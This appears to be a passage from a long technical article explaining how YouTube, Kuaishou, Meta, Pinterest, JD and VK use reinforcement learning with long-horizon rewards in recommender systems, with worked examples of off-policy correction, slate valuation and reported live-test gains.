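Chen, Beutel and colleagues (2018), in *Top-K Off-Policy Correction for a REINFORCE Recommender System*, adapted a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm called REINFORCE to a YouTube candidate generator that chooses among millions of videos. A neural network condenses the user's history into an embedding s, the user state, and each video a has an embedding vₐ of the same length. The policy gives the video the probability

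π(a|s) = exp(s·vₐ) / Σ_b exp(s·v_b)

where the sum runs over all videos, so a video becomes more probable the better its embedding matches the user's.

For every recommendation in the log, the learner changes the model's parameters in proportion to

R · ∇ log π(a|s)

The gradient ∇ log π(a|s) is the direction that raises the probability of recommending video a to a user in state s. R is the discounted total of rewards from that recommendation onwards, and it scales the step. If the reward is minutes watched, a recommendation followed by 40 minutes of viewing gets four times the weight of one followed by 10. If R were 1 for every watched video and 0 for the rest, training would produce an ordinary model that predicts which video the user watches next.

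R therefore determines the horizon, and Chen and colleagues summed it over 4 to 10 hours. In the earlier example, video A yields more minutes today and video B more tomorrow. Most of tomorrow's viewing would fall outside this window, so the generator would usually still favor A.

REINFORCE assumes that the policy being trained also chose the videos in the log. This was not true at YouTube, where the data arrived in batches some hours old and other recommenders had made many of the logged choices. Chen and colleagues showed the consequence in a toy example with ten items, whose rewards rise from 1 for item 1 to 10 for item 10. The old policy favoured the worst items, showing item 1 in 10 of 55 cases and item 10 in 1 of 55. An uncorrected learner ends up choosing items in proportion to their reward times their old frequency. It therefore chooses items 1 and 10 equally often, about 4.5% of the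 time each, although item 10 gives ten times the reward.

The remedy is to multiply each update by an importance weight, π(a|s)/β(a|s), where β is the probability that the old system would have shown the item. Suppose the old system showed a video to 50% of similar users and the new policy would show it to 10%. Each logged example then counts for 0.2. If the old system showed a video to 1% and the new policy would show it to 10%, each example counts for 10. Writing g(a) for the update that item a produces, the average over the log becomes

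Σ β(a) · [π(a)/β(a)] · g(a) = Σ π(a) · g(a)

which is the average over data that the new policy would have collected itself. With this correction, the learner in the toy service finds the best policy and always shows item 10.

Chen and colleagues had to estimate β because the log came from several recommenders, many of which the team did not control and some of which always made the same choice in the same situation. The team trained a second output of the network to predict which video those recommenders together would show, and kept this training from changing the user state that the main policy uses.

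The exact correction multiplies the ratio for the current recommendation by a further ratio for every later step, because the old system also chose the videos that followed. This product can become very large or very small, so Chen and colleagues used only the ratio for the current recommendation and capped it at about 20. *Session-Level Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval using REINFORCE with Multi-Step Off-Policy Correction* (2026) builds on their method but multiplies ratios over several steps.

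The shortcut limits planning because R records what happened while the old recommenders chose the later videos. In the earlier two-lecture example, weighting only the first choice doesn't correct for an old system that never recommended the second lecture.

### Filling a page

The algorithm so far learns to pick one video, but a candidate generator returns many. Left alone, it puts nearly all its probability on the single best item. Chen and colleagues therefore trained it for the chance that a video appears at all when the system draws K times from the policy:

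α(a|s) = 1 − (1 − π(a|s))^K

This adds a factor to each update, namely the derivative of α with respect to π:

λ = K · (1 − π(a|s))^(K−1)

YouTube used K = 16. For a video with a probability near zero, λ is close to 16, so the learner raises the probability of a promising but neglected video much faster than it would without λ. At a probability of 10%, λ falls to 3.3, and at 50% to about 0.0005. A video that is almost certain to make the page therefore gets almost no further increase, which leaves probability for other videos. In a second toy service with one item worth 10, one worth 9 and eight worth 1, the learner without λ gave almost all the probability to the item worth 10, while the learner with λ also kept the item worth 9.

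The derivation assumes that a user interacts with at most one video on the page and that a video's value doesn't depend on its neighbours. A page of sixteen near-identical clips would violate the second assumption.

### Less than one percent at a time

Chen and colleagues tested the pieces one after another on YouTube users, over several days each.

| Change | Compared with | Watch time | Videos watched |
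|---|---|---|---|
| Draw some videos at random from the policy and train on the results | Always taking the most probable videos | +0.07% | Not reported |
| Add the importance weight | Weighting by reward only | No significant change | +0.53% |
| Add the top-K factor, K = 16 | Importance weight only | +0.85% | −0.16% |
| Lower K to 8 | K = 16 | +0.15% | Not reported |

The gains in the watch-time column cannot be meaningfully added together, because each successful change went into production, where it became the control for the next test and supplied the next model's training data. Chen and colleagues warn that later experiments cannot be compared with the earlier system. For example, introducing the top-K factor raised watch time by 0.85%, but removing it after the launch lowered watch time by only 0.66%.

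The importance weight had its clearest effect on which videos the generator proposed. The share of proposals from outside the most frequently proposed videos nearly tripled, because videos no longer gained an advantage from how often older models had shown them. Chen and colleagues took the 0.53% rise in videos watched as a sign that users enjoyed the service more. The top-K change then lowered the number of videos watched and raised watch time, which they also counted as an improvement.

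The control and test models used the same reward function in every experiment. The gains come from better use of logged data and from filling the page better. No experiment compared a reward summed over hours with one that stopped at the recommended video, so the 0.85% gain does not measure the benefit of a longer horizon.

The often-repeated claim that reinforcement learning was YouTube's largest launch in two years is plausible, but the published experiments can't confirm it. People usually trace the claim to a 2019 talk by Minmin Chen, the first author of the REINFORCE paper. A 33-minute video of the talk is listed as *Reinforcement Learning for Recommender Systems*, with the subtitle "a case study on YouTube". The paper itself doesn't rank launches or report how much the whole REINFORCE generator gained over the system before it. Wang and colleagues report seven changes to the watch-page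 ranker in 2026, none of which moved their company-level metric by more than 0.06%. On average, these changes still beat 64% of the page's other launches from the preceding six months. A gain of 0.85% would be very large by that standard, although the metrics and the years differ. Even a large launch would be weak evidence about the horizon.

### SlateQ: the value of a page

A year after the REINFORCE paper, Ie and colleagues brought longer-term value into the ranker itself. Their method, SlateQ, addresses the difficulty of valuing a slate, the list of videos a recommender shows at once. A thousand candidates and ten places give about 10³⁰ ordered slates, too many for any system to learn a separate value for each.

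Two assumptions make the problem manageable. A user picks at most one video from a slate, and what happens next depends only on the picked video. The first holds on YouTube's homepage by construction, since someone who comes back for a second video counts as making a new visit. The second is an approximation, because a thumbnail that nobody clicks can still arouse curiosity or annoyance. Given both, the value of slate A for a user in state s is

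Q(s, A) = Σ P(i|s, A) · Q̄(s, i)

Here P(i|s, A) is the probability that the user clicks video i when it appears in that slate, and Q̄(s, i) is the video's LTV once clicked. The sum includes the option of clicking nothing, which we value at zero in this example. Suppose videos A and B have LTVs after a click of 14.5 and 17.8, the totals from earlier, and the user clicks A with probability 3/8, B with 1/8 and nothing with 1/2. The slate is worth 3/8 × 14.5 + 1/8 × 17.8 = 7.7. If we replace A with a second video just like B, and the relative appeal of each option stays the same, the chance of any click falls to 1/3 and the slate is worth 5.9. A video that users are more likely to click can therefore add more to a slate than one with a higher LTV.

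YouTube already had a model that predicted clicks, so the new part was Q̄. For each clicked video, the training procedure builds a label from two consecutive homepage visits:

LTV label = engagement now + discount × Σ P(j|s′, A′) · Q̄(s′, j)

The sum estimates the value of the next homepage A′, which the user sees in the new state s′. It uses an older copy of the same network, which the engineers refresh periodically. The label for today's video thus includes an estimate of the next visit's value, which the network learned from estimates of the visit after that, and so on. The value of later visits can therefore affect the labels for much earlier ones, even though each training example covers only two visits.

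Ie and colleagues made the discount depend on elapsed time, because some users return to the homepage after ten minutes and others after ten days. The discount between visits at times t₁ and t₂ is γ^((t₂−t₁)/c), where c sets the time scale. If γ were 0.9 and c one day, engagement an hour later would keep 99.6% of its weight and engagement a week later 48%. They also cut off each user's sequence after N days. They do not publish γ, c or N, so readers can't tell how long the horizon is.

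The live test ran for three weeks on a small fraction of homepage users. The control was YouTube's production ranker, which scored videos by immediate expected engagement. The test version kept the ranker's network structure, inputs and other predictions, and changed only the engagement term, from an immediate estimate to an estimate of long-term value. SlateQ is therefore much better evidence than REINFORCE about the effect of a longer horizon. Users in the test group had more engagement time per session, and the difference was statistically significant throughout. Ie and colleagues show its size only in a graph, and they don't report whether people came back more often or were more satisfied.

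They also do not report a launch. Co-author Craig Boutilier called the test "a large-scale experiment with YouTube" in the abstract of his talk *Reinforcement Learning in Recommender Systems*. That description fits an experiment on a small share of YouTube's huge audience.

### Simulated users with changing interests

Before the live test, Ie and colleagues compared several versions of the method on simulated users. Every item in the simulation belongs to one of 20 topics, 14 of low average quality and 6 of high. A user chooses by topic from three recommended items and discovers an item's quality only after consuming it. Each user starts a session with a budget of 200 units of time. An item uses 4 units, minus a bonus that grows with its quality, so good items make the session last longer.

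| Recommender | Average engagement per session | Average quality |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 159.2 | −0.59 |
| Myopic (γ = 0) | 166.3 | −0.54 |
| Version used in the live test (γ = 1) | 168.4 | −0.49 |
| Best long-horizon version (γ = 1) | 174.6 | −0.31 |

The best long-horizon recommender produced 5% more engagement than the better of two equally matched myopic recommenders, and it recommended better items. The version deployed on YouTube achieved only about a quarter of that gain. It used a simpler method to build slates, and it learned the value of the policy already running, then improved that policy by a single step.

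The users' interests also drift as they consume items. An item usually strengthens whatever inclination the user already had toward its topic, and strong interests move less than weak ones. The recommender can observe these interests exactly. It may therefore gain in the long run by showing an item from a better topic now, even if immediate engagement is lower, so that the user will choose that topic more readily later. Ie and colleagues deliberately modelled this benefit of steering users, because they wanted to study "how our RL methods learn to influence user interests".

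Steering users' interests is good for them in this simulation, because only high quality prolongs a session. But the recommender is rewarded for engagement, and quality is only a means to that. If the designers had made sessions last longer on topics that made users anxious, the same algorithm would have been rewarded for cultivating an interest in those topics. The simulation shows that a long-horizon learner can increase engagement when it can influence users' interests, but not how much of the increase came from that influence. There is no comparison with users whose interests stay fixed, and a recommender could also have gained by choosing better items within topics people already liked.

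### From REINFORCE to a learned ranking formula

*Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Recommender Systems*, a 2022 conference paper by Minmin Chen and five co-authors, returned to candidate selection from logged data. *Δ-OPE* (2024), a study of how to evaluate recommendation policies, lists it alongside the REINFORCE work. Actor-critic methods train two models. The actor is a policy, as in REINFORCE. The critic estimates the total reward that follows each choice, and the actor learns from this estimate instead of relying only on the total in the log. An off-policy critic can try to estimate what would follow if the new policy also made the later choices, which the single importance weight leaves out. It still needs examples of those later choices in the log. It can also use any discount factor, so switching to such a method doesn't by itself lengthen the horizon.

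*Learned Ranking Function* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) describes a change in how YouTube's ranker combines its predictions of immediate responses. The ranker had used a hand-designed formula, whose settings engineers tuned by automated search. The Learned Ranking Function (LRF) replaced that formula with a small neural network. The large model still predicts clicks, watch time and other immediate responses, and the LRF uses these predictions to estimate the value of what happens afterward.

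Wu and colleagues start from the observation that someone who abandons the list of videos next to the player may return through the homepage an hour later. Suppose a user who leaves now would still watch 20 minutes later on, whereas clicking a certain video would lead to a total of 35. The click adds only 15 minutes, a difference they call the lift. A ranker that assigned abandonment a value of zero would credit the video with all 35.

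To put the videos in order, the LRF assumes that a user goes down the list and, at each video, clicks it with probability p, leaves with probability q, or moves on to the next. Let L be a video's lift. Placing X directly before Y is worth

p_X·L_X + (1 − p_X − q_X) · p_Y·L_Y

and the reverse order swaps the letters. Subtracting one from the other shows that X should come first if

[p_X / (p_X + q_X)] · L_X > [p_Y / (p_Y + q_Y)] · L_Y

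The system can therefore score each video separately and sort by score, even though it is optimizing a whole page. Suppose X has a 10% chance of a click, a 10% chance of driving the user away and a lift of 20, while Y has 5%, 1% and 15. X scores 10/(10 + 10) × 20 = 10 and Y scores 5/(5 + 1) × 15 = 12.5, so Y goes first. If the system multiplied click probability by lift, X would go first, with 2 to Y's 0.75. Putting Y first is better because the user gets a chance to click it before seeing X, the riskier video.

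YouTube first launched a simpler version that multiplied the click prediction by the lift. It beat the old formula by 0.21% on a metric of long-term user satisfaction (95% confidence interval 0.04% to 0.38%). Accounting for departures added 0.66% (0.60% to 0.72%). Neither figure isolates the effect of the horizon. The first change introduced both a learned formula and a longer view of rewards, while the second improved the model of how people move down a page, with the lift already in place. Both experiments lasted about a week.

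Training the LRF is simpler than training SlateQ. The LRF learns from user histories of the past few days and fits its estimates to the rewards those users went on to generate. It doesn't add an estimate of the next visit's value, so within one round of training it cannot credit a video with anything that happens after the recorded history ends. The main reward is satisfaction with the videos watched, and the system must also meet minimum levels for secondary objectives. To enforce these minimums, Wu and colleagues occasionally move a random candidate to the top and check how well the ranking score correlates with the *immediate* rewards from such videos. Some of the ranker's constraints therefore rest on myopic measurements, although it is built for later value.

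### How much of YouTube, and how far ahead

| System | Part of YouTube | What it counts of the future | Status in the papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE | One of many candidate generators for the homepage and watch page | 4–10 hours | In production |
| SlateQ | Homepage ranker | Up to N days, N not published | Three-week test |
| LRF | Ranking formula on the watch page, then the homepage and Shorts | Rewards within histories from the past few days | Launched |
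| Ranker described in 2026 | Watch page | A reward built from interactions within sessions | In production |

YouTube's ranking is therefore not just myopic prediction, and describing recommenders as click predictors is out of date for its largest pages. The LRF matters most because it orders everything on the shortlist, whereas REINFORCE was one of many candidate generators, which can only propose videos. In a February 2026 paper, Wang and colleagues cite the LRF when they describe the current watch-page ranker as value-based reinforcement learning, which estimates the long-term value of a ranking and sorts accordingly. They don't say whether the 2018 generator still runs.

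The LRF, the part of the 2024 system that looked ahead, was small, however. It had on the order of ten thousand parameters, while the network in the SlateQ test had more than 2.7 million between its hidden layers alone. Its inputs were the large model's predictions, the user's context, such as demographics, and features of the video, such as its topic. Wu and colleagues limited its categorical features to those with few possible values, which rules out a separate embedding for each user or video. Such a network could learn that a topic tends to keep a certain group of viewers coming back over several days. It has little capacity to learn a plan for changing a particular person, except to the extent that the large model's predictions already capture that person's habits.

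These papers all use the phrase "long-term", for periods ranging from an afternoon to an unspecified number of days. The longest horizon any of them gives a number for is ten hours. The 2026 paper describes a reward built from interactions within a session. The ranker may therefore count nothing after the session, or the value function may add up such rewards over several sessions. Wang and colleagues don't report the discount factor or the length of the training histories, which would show which reading is correct.

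The reward could also serve a goal much further off than the period over which the system adds it up, just as a weight on saving a video can stand in for the next day's viewing. An abstract on Google Research's page *Minmin Chen* describes a search through user logs for behaviour that predicts more frequent visits five months later. Chen and her co-authors then used this behaviour as a reward in a reinforcement-learning recommender on an unnamed platform with billions of users. Wang and colleagues mention about a hundred signals and combinations that engineers might use in YouTube's reward, including survey answers and retention metrics, but don't list the ones in use.

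The omissions are understandable, since YouTube competes for viewers and has to deal with people gaming its system, but they leave outsiders unable to work out how strongly it favours next week's viewing over tonight's. The live results measure watch time, engagement and a company metric of satisfaction, but not whether viewers' interests changed, although Ie and colleagues had made changing interests a central feature of their simulated users.

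## Reinforcement learning for return visits at other companies

Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video company, has published several details that YouTube leaves out. *Reinforcing User Retention in a Billion Scale Short Video Recommender System* (Cai, Zuo and colleagues, 2023) describes RLUR, a reinforcement-learning system designed to bring people back to the app sooner. The paper gives the system's reward, its discount factor and the results of a live test that ran for more than 100 days.

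### Setting weights instead of picking videos

Kuaishou scores candidate videos with a weighted sum of predicted responses, as X and TikTok do, and RLUR sets only the weights. X publishes one set of weights for everyone, whereas RLUR produces a new set each time the app requests more videos. The weights depend on the user's age, gender, location and recent activity, as well as the candidate videos and the context of the request. The app then shows the six videos with the highest scores.

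This makes the learning problem much smaller. There are about 10¹⁸ ways to pick and order six videos from 1,000 candidates, and the candidates change whenever people upload new ones. RLUR instead picks eight weights between 0 and 4, one each for watch time, short views, long views, likes, follows, forwards, comments and visits to the creator's page. A weight on likes has the same meaning for a new video as for an old one, so what the system learns from one request carries over to others.

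No weight in RLUR can be negative, so a video with lower predictions than another on all eight responses can never outrank it. RLUR therefore cannot promote such a video because of a taste it might create later. The policy can still treat users differently, for example by learning to raise the comment weight for a certain kind of user who comes back sooner after arguing in the comments.

### Time until the next visit

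A session starts when the user opens the app and ends when they leave. RLUR's main signal is the gap between the last request of one session and the first request of the next. The system tries to minimize

T₁ + γ·T₂ + γ²·T₃ + …

where T₁ is the gap after the current session, T₂ the gap after the next one, and so on. Cai and colleagues set γ to 0.95, which worked better than the other values they tried. They apply it only when a session ends. If they discounted at every request, a gap 50 requests away would keep only 8% of its weight.

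One step of discounting is therefore one visit, and the horizon in days depends on the person. A gap 14 visits later keeps about half its weight. Fourteen visits take less than three days for someone who opens the app five times a day and more than three months for someone who opens it once a week. Both periods are much longer than ten hours, the longest horizon stated as a number in YouTube's papers.

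RLUR is an actor-critic method whose critic estimates the discounted sum of gaps between visits. Return times are noisy because a holiday or a news event can affect them more than any feed does, so RLUR divides each gap by an estimate of how long it was likely to be. A separate model predicts the probability p that the user will return within a threshold, set so that 60% of gaps are shorter. Since a share 1 − p of gaps last at least as long as the threshold, the average gap must be at least (1 − p) times the threshold, and RLUR uses this lower bound as its estimate. With a threshold of 10 hours and p = 50%, the estimate is 5 hours, and a gap of 10 hours gets a value of 2. RLUR caps this value at 3, so in this example all gaps of 15 hours or more count the same.

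Frequent users return quickly whatever the feed shows them, and their data would dominate training, so Cai and colleagues train separate policies for highly active and less active users. The gap between visits is known only after hours or days, and the policy may have changed by then. They report that this made ordinary methods unstable, so they adjust the training loss to reduce the influence of examples that no longer fit the current policy.

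RLUR also has a second critic, which estimates immediate rewards during the session. These are the seconds watched plus the number of likes, follows, comments and shares, with a bonus for unfamiliar user histories. The actor's training combines both critics, so RLUR optimizes for keeping people watching as well as for retention.

### Small gains in a very large app

Cai and colleagues first compared methods on users they simulated from public Kuaishou logs. The cross-entropy method, a common way to tune ranking weights, tries random sets of weights, keeps the best and searches near them.

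| Method | Average time until return | Return the next day |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy method | 2.036 days | 58.7% |
| RLUR with return times only, γ = 0 | 2.001 days | 59.6% |
| RLUR with return times only, γ = 0.9 | 1.961 days | 60.1% |
| Full RLUR | 1.892 days | 61.8% |

The two middle rows differ only in γ, so comparing them shows that counting visits beyond the next one shortened the average gap by 2%. The additions for noise, user groups and delay shortened it by another 3.5%. Even the version with γ = 0 counted the time until the next visit, so it was not myopic in the sense used for click predictors.

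In the live test, one random group of Kuaishou users got RLUR and another got weights from the cross-entropy method. The difference between the groups grew slowly for 80 days, rose sharply until day 100 and then levelled off. Users with RLUR opened the app 0.45% more often. Daily active users rose by 0.2%, next-day retention by 0.053% and seven-day retention by 0.063%. On an app with 400 million daily users, a 0.2% rise is 800,000 more people a day. Cai and colleagues state that Kuaishou has fully launched the system. Because the test compared two complete systems, it doesn't show how much of the gain came from the longer horizon.

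Like the previous system, *PrefRec* (Xue, Sun and colleagues, 2023), a paper with several Kuaishou co-authors, treats return visits as a sign of satisfaction. It starts from the premise that when someone begins to visit more often, nobody can tell which recommendation caused it. A "teacher", either a person or a program, therefore compares two histories of user behaviour and prefers the one in which the user becomes more active. A reward model trained on these comparisons supplies a reward for each recommendation. But a person may visit more often out of habit, and neither system's reward would distinguish habit from satisfaction.

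### Kuaishou's search engine in 2026

Kuaishou's engineers have since applied the idea of learned weights to search. Zhou, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *SaFRO*, describe a policy that sets the weights for each search from features of the user, the query and the videos found. They compute a satisfaction reward as

r = (1 − rephrased) · (0.5·g + 0.5·returned)

Here "rephrased" is 1 if the user follows up with a related query, which suggests that the first search failed. The number g is between 0 and 1, and is higher the sooner the user searches again relative to that user's usual timing. "Returned" is 1 if the user searches again the next day.

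A reward model learns to predict r from a query and its list of results. To train the policy, the system samples 32 sets of weights for the same query, ranks the videos with each set and scores the resulting lists. Each list's score is the predicted r plus a measure of how near the top the list places videos that users clicked or played for long, minus a penalty if an irrelevant video appears near the top. The system then makes sets of weights that score above the group's average more probable, with an adjustment for how the query compares with others.

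SaFRO's policy gets credit for one list at a time and never adds up rewards over later searches. Although it uses reinforcement learning, its horizon comes only from the reward, which includes the next day. Its horizon is thus shorter than that of RLUR, which came three years earlier. Search also provides less data to learn from than a feed, since people often leave a search engine as soon as they find what they want. Positive interactions are about a tenth as dense in Kuaishou's search as in its feed, and users' search histories are about a hundredth as long.

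In offline tests, Zhou and colleagues measured retention with a simulator, a model that predicts from search logs whether a user will return the next day. It predicted a return rate of 81.7% for SaFRO and 80.1% for RLUR applied to the same task. These numbers depend on the simulator being right about rankings that users never saw. A two-month live test on 10% of search traffic provides better evidence. Compared with a reinforcement-learning system built for engagement, SaFRO raised watch time by 0.61% and reduced rephrased queries by 0.32%. It also raised search retention, and its lead grew during the test, though Zhou and colleagues show the size of that lead only in a graph. They don't say whether Kuaishou later used SaFRO for all searches.

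### Auctions, shopping and notifications

Engineers at Meta AI also added long-term value to an existing score. Xu, Bhandari and colleagues (2023), in *Optimizing Long-term Value for Auction-Based Recommender Systems via On-Policy Reinforcement Learning*, worked on a system that recommends items by auction to about 2 billion people a day. The auction multiplies each bid by the estimated chance of a conversion, meaning an action such as a purchase or subscription. Xu and colleagues blended this auction score f with a value Q:

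score = (1 − α)·f + α·Q

Q is the user's expected discounted number of conversions if the system shows the item now and runs the old auction afterwards. The method is on-policy because it estimates the auction's value from data that the auction produced, so it needs no importance weights. The engineers then took one step of policy improvement on the old auction, as in YouTube's SlateQ test.

They set α to 0.96, but Q was so much smaller than f that it contributed less than 8% of the score. For example, if item X has f = 100 and Q = 0.2, and item Y has f = 98 and Q = 0.3, then X scores 0.04 × 100 + 0.96 × 0.2 = 4.192 and Y scores 0.04 × 98 + 0.96 × 0.3 = 4.208, so Y wins. Whenever the blend picks a different item from the auction, that item has a lower f, so it must have a higher Q. If the estimates of Q are exact, the new policy can never lower expected total conversions.

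The reward was 1 for a conversion and 0 otherwise, so it didn't count return visits directly. The system looked about two weeks ahead, with an implied discount factor of 0.8 per day. In a six-week test with 40 million users in each group, conversions rose by 4–10% while the number of items shown stayed about the same. This is a large effect, but the test doesn't isolate the value of looking ahead. Q includes immediate conversions, and the old auction also favoured high bids, so giving conversions more weight could increase them even without looking ahead (γ = 0). Xu and colleagues don't report the effect on revenue or a full launch.

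Researchers at the online retailer JD and Tsinghua University tried a more ambitious design, FeedRec, in which reinforcement learning picks the products themselves (Zou, Song and colleagues, 2019, *Reinforcement Learning to Optimize Long-term User Engagement in Recommender Systems*). Its reward adds up clicks, how far the user scrolls and a term that grows as the time between visits shrinks. They set γ to 0.9 per product, so a reward 13 products away, the average length of a visit, keeps about a quarter of its weight.

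FeedRec was tested on simulated users and on logs but not on live customers, partly because a live test could annoy them. Reweighting the logged visits gave an estimated average return time of 3.9 days, compared with 5.7 for the best rival method. This evaluation used only two days of logs, which is little when visits are about five days apart on average. The version rewarded only for quick returns also had more estimated clicks per visit (3.7) than the version rewarded only for clicks (2.6). Return times may be a better training signal, or the estimates may be unreliable.

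Facebook used reinforcement learning to decide whether to send or drop a notification. This is the main case study in *Horizon* (2018), a paper about the company's reinforcement-learning platform, also called Horizon. For each possible notification, a neural network estimates the total future reward of sending it and of dropping it, and the system chooses the option with the higher estimate. According to *Reinforcement Learning Applications* (2019), the reward reflects people's activity on Facebook and the number of notifications sent, presumably so that the policy cannot gain by sending everything. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) reports that the policy replaced a supervised system for some notifications and raised both activity and "meaningful interactions". The survey explains that the older system could not capture value that arrives long after the decision to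 send. A notification is an attempt to bring someone back, so its effect on visits is easier to trace than the effect of one video in a feed.

### Looking ahead within a session

Other recent work optimizes for the rest of the current visit. In *RecoMind*, Ben Ayed, Singh and colleagues (2025) trained a video ranker at Pinterest on simulated sessions, using the company's existing prediction model to imitate users. The reward is the predicted probability that the user saves a video. With a discount factor of γ = 0.75, a reward five videos later keeps 24% of its weight.

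They tested it on 40 million users against a ranker that sorted videos by the same model's prediction of an immediate save. Saves rose by 3.7%, videos watched by 8.9% and videos watched for at least ten seconds by 15.8%. Both systems optimized for saves and differed mainly in their time horizon, so the result is fairly direct evidence that even a short horizon can matter. But a ranker that considers only saves is a weak baseline. Most of the rankers described earlier combine several predictions, and some of the gain in viewing may have come from including viewing at all, which the baseline did not.

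In July 2026, researchers at the Russian company VK and a Moscow university published *Session-Level Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval using REINFORCE with Multi-Step Off-Policy Correction*. The paper addresses the shortcut in YouTube's REINFORCE system, which weighted each logged recommendation by a single ratio, the probability of that recommendation under the new policy divided by its probability under the old one. The VK team multiplies up to ten such ratios, for the current recommendation and up to nine that follow. A logged outcome therefore counts for less if the new policy would be unlikely to make the same later recommendations as the old one.

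They trained a candidate generator on a public dataset of five billion interactions with a music service. The reward for each track is 1 for a like plus up to 0.1 depending on the share of the track the user heard, with a discount factor of γ = 0.9 within a session. They then estimated the total reward per session by combining logged outcomes with a model of user responses.

| Training method | Estimated reward per session |
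|---|---|
| Supervised, on tracks users liked or finished | 0.618 |
| REINFORCE without correction | 0.613 |
| REINFORCE with one ratio | 0.625 |
| REINFORCE with ten ratios | 0.631 |

Without correction, reinforcement learning did worse than ordinary supervised training. Using ten ratios instead of one raised the estimate by about 1%, and using fifteen raised it no further.

The VK team also made the system plan when it serves a recommendation. It simulates several possible sequences of eight tracks, predicts the user's responses and plays the first track of the best sequence. With enough simulated sequences, the supervised model slightly outperformed the REINFORCE model. A predictor trained on immediate responses can thus be used for planning without further training. However, the team used the same response model to choose and evaluate the sequences, and all of these results are offline.

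### What companies report

| Company and year | What reinforcement learning controls | Reward | Horizon | Live gain | Full deployment stated? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kuaishou feed, 2023 | Eight ranking weights | Shorter gaps between visits, plus immediate engagement | γ = 0.95 per visit | App opens +0.45%, daily users +0.2% | Yes |
| Kuaishou search, 2026 | Ranking weights | Engagement, no rephrasing, further searches | Next day | Watch time +0.61%, retention up | No |
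| Meta auction, 2023 | A small part of the auction score | Conversions | About two weeks | Conversions +4–10% | No |
| JD, 2019 | Products shown | Clicks, scrolling, quick returns | γ = 0.9 per product | No live test | No |
| Facebook notifications, 2018 | Send or drop | Activity, number of notifications sent | Beyond the immediate response | Activity up | For some notifications |
| Pinterest, 2025 | Order of videos | Predicted saves | γ = 0.75 per video | Saves +3.7%, longer watches +15.8% | No |
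| VK, 2026 | Candidate tracks | Likes and listening | γ = 0.9 per track, one session | No live test | No |

Companies mostly publish successes, so the gains in the table probably overstate what a typical attempt achieves. Companies also seldom say which methods stayed in use. For example, Zhou and colleagues, who work at Kuaishou, compare SaFRO with RLUR and other methods but don't mention whether RLUR still sets the weights in the main feed.

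## Why long-horizon learning is difficult in production

Kuaishou's RLUR is unusual because, for an occasional user, it counts visits months away. *Optimizing Audio Recommendations for the Long-Term* (2023), a paper about Spotify, says that companies that apply reinforcement learning to recommendations often optimize only a very short session, and that for longer-running interactions "measurement challenges become crippling". Much of the difficulty is that a company cannot try thousands of policies on its users, so it has to learn each new policy largely from logs of what people did under an old one.

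### Weights that multiply

YouTube's REINFORCE system used importance weights to correct for the mismatch between the old policy that produced the logs and the new policy being trained. Each weight is the new policy's probability of making a recommendation divided by the old policy's. The exact correction multiplies these weights over a whole sequence of recommendations. If the new policy is 1.5 times as likely as the old one to make each of 20 logged choices, the sequence gets a weight of 1.5²⁰, or about 3,300. This also multiplies the effect of anything that happened to that user by chance, such as a holiday or a lost phone.

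Suppose the old policy chose at random between a documentary and a comedy at each step, and the new one would choose the documentary 75% of the time. The ratio of the new probability to the old is 1.5 for a documentary and 0.5 for a comedy, and a session's weight is the product of its ratios. Over many sessions of 20 choices, the weights average 1. But a session with ten of each, the most common split, has a weight of only 0.06, while a session with 20 documentaries, which occurs about once in a million sessions, has a weight of about 3,300.

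The average squared weight measures how much information this loses. It is (1.5² + 0.5²)/2 = 1.25 for one choice and 1.25²⁰, or about 87, for 20. A million logged sessions of 20 choices therefore provide roughly as much information as 11,500 sessions collected with the new policy. For 100 choices, about half an hour of 20-second videos, the average squared weight is nearly 5 billion.

Some remedies reduce the variance without adding bias. *Optimal Baseline Corrections for Off-Policy Contextual Bandits* (Gupta, Jeunen et al., 2024) subtracts a constant from every reward before weighting it and adds the constant back afterwards. If most sessions last about 30 minutes, subtracting 30 means that the extreme weights multiply only the deviations from 30. *Δ-OPE* estimates the difference between a new policy and the current one, so recommendations that both policies would make equally often drop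 out of the calculation. Both methods treat each recommendation as a separate decision, so neither removes the product of ratios in a long sequence.

For sequences, engineers usually accept some bias. They can cap the weights, but YouTube's cap of 20, which it applied to a single ratio, would take effect at the eighth choice in the example. It would most severely undercount the sessions that the new policy favours most. Loosening the cap can also reduce watch time. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* reports a 0.52% fall when YouTube raised its cap from about 20 to about 148. The VK team, which multiplied up to ten ratios, got its best balance of estimated reward and stability with a cap of 0.5. A cap that low lets the correction discount outcomes that the new policy would be unlikely to reproduce, but barely lets it favour those that the policy would make more common.

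Engineers can also leave out ratios, as YouTube did when it kept only the ratio for the current recommendation. If two recommendations work well only together, as in the example of the two lectures, the learner then cannot discover this unless the old system already paired them. Its effective planning horizon is therefore shorter than the period over which it adds up rewards.

*Improving Long-Term Metrics in Recommendation Systems using Short-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* (2021) tested a method that looks only a short way ahead. In simulations, it did better than both a one-step method and full reinforcement learning from logs. The paper attributes the weaker results of full reinforcement learning to large errors in estimating how much better one action is than the policy's usual choice.

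### Choices missing from the log

Reweighting cannot help with a video that the old policy never showed, because the log contains no outcome to reweight. The old policy must have had some chance of showing everything the new one might show, a requirement Gupta and colleagues call common support. A ranker that always shows the highest-scoring items violates this requirement for most of its candidates. Companies can therefore collect data with a separate logging policy that adds randomness to the production system.

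The critic in an actor-critic system estimates a value even for choices that never appear in the log. These estimates are extrapolations, and a system that picks the highest one tends to pick a choice whose value is greatly overestimated. The usual remedy is to deliberately lower the estimates for choices that are rare in the log. *Multi-Task Fusion via Reinforcement Learning for Long-Term User Satisfaction in Recommender Systems* (2022), a paper about a large short-video platform, evaluates policies with a critic trained to keep its estimates below the policies' true value.

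Pessimism is hard to calibrate. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* describes how engineers at Meta used a penalty of this kind to train a system that bids for advertisers. In their simulator, performance swung abruptly when the penalty was absent or a tenth as strong as the setting they chose, and a penalty ten times as strong left almost no gain. Pessimism also keeps the new policy close to the old one, so this kind of learning is least likely to find strategies very different from those earlier versions of the system tried.

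### One item among hundreds

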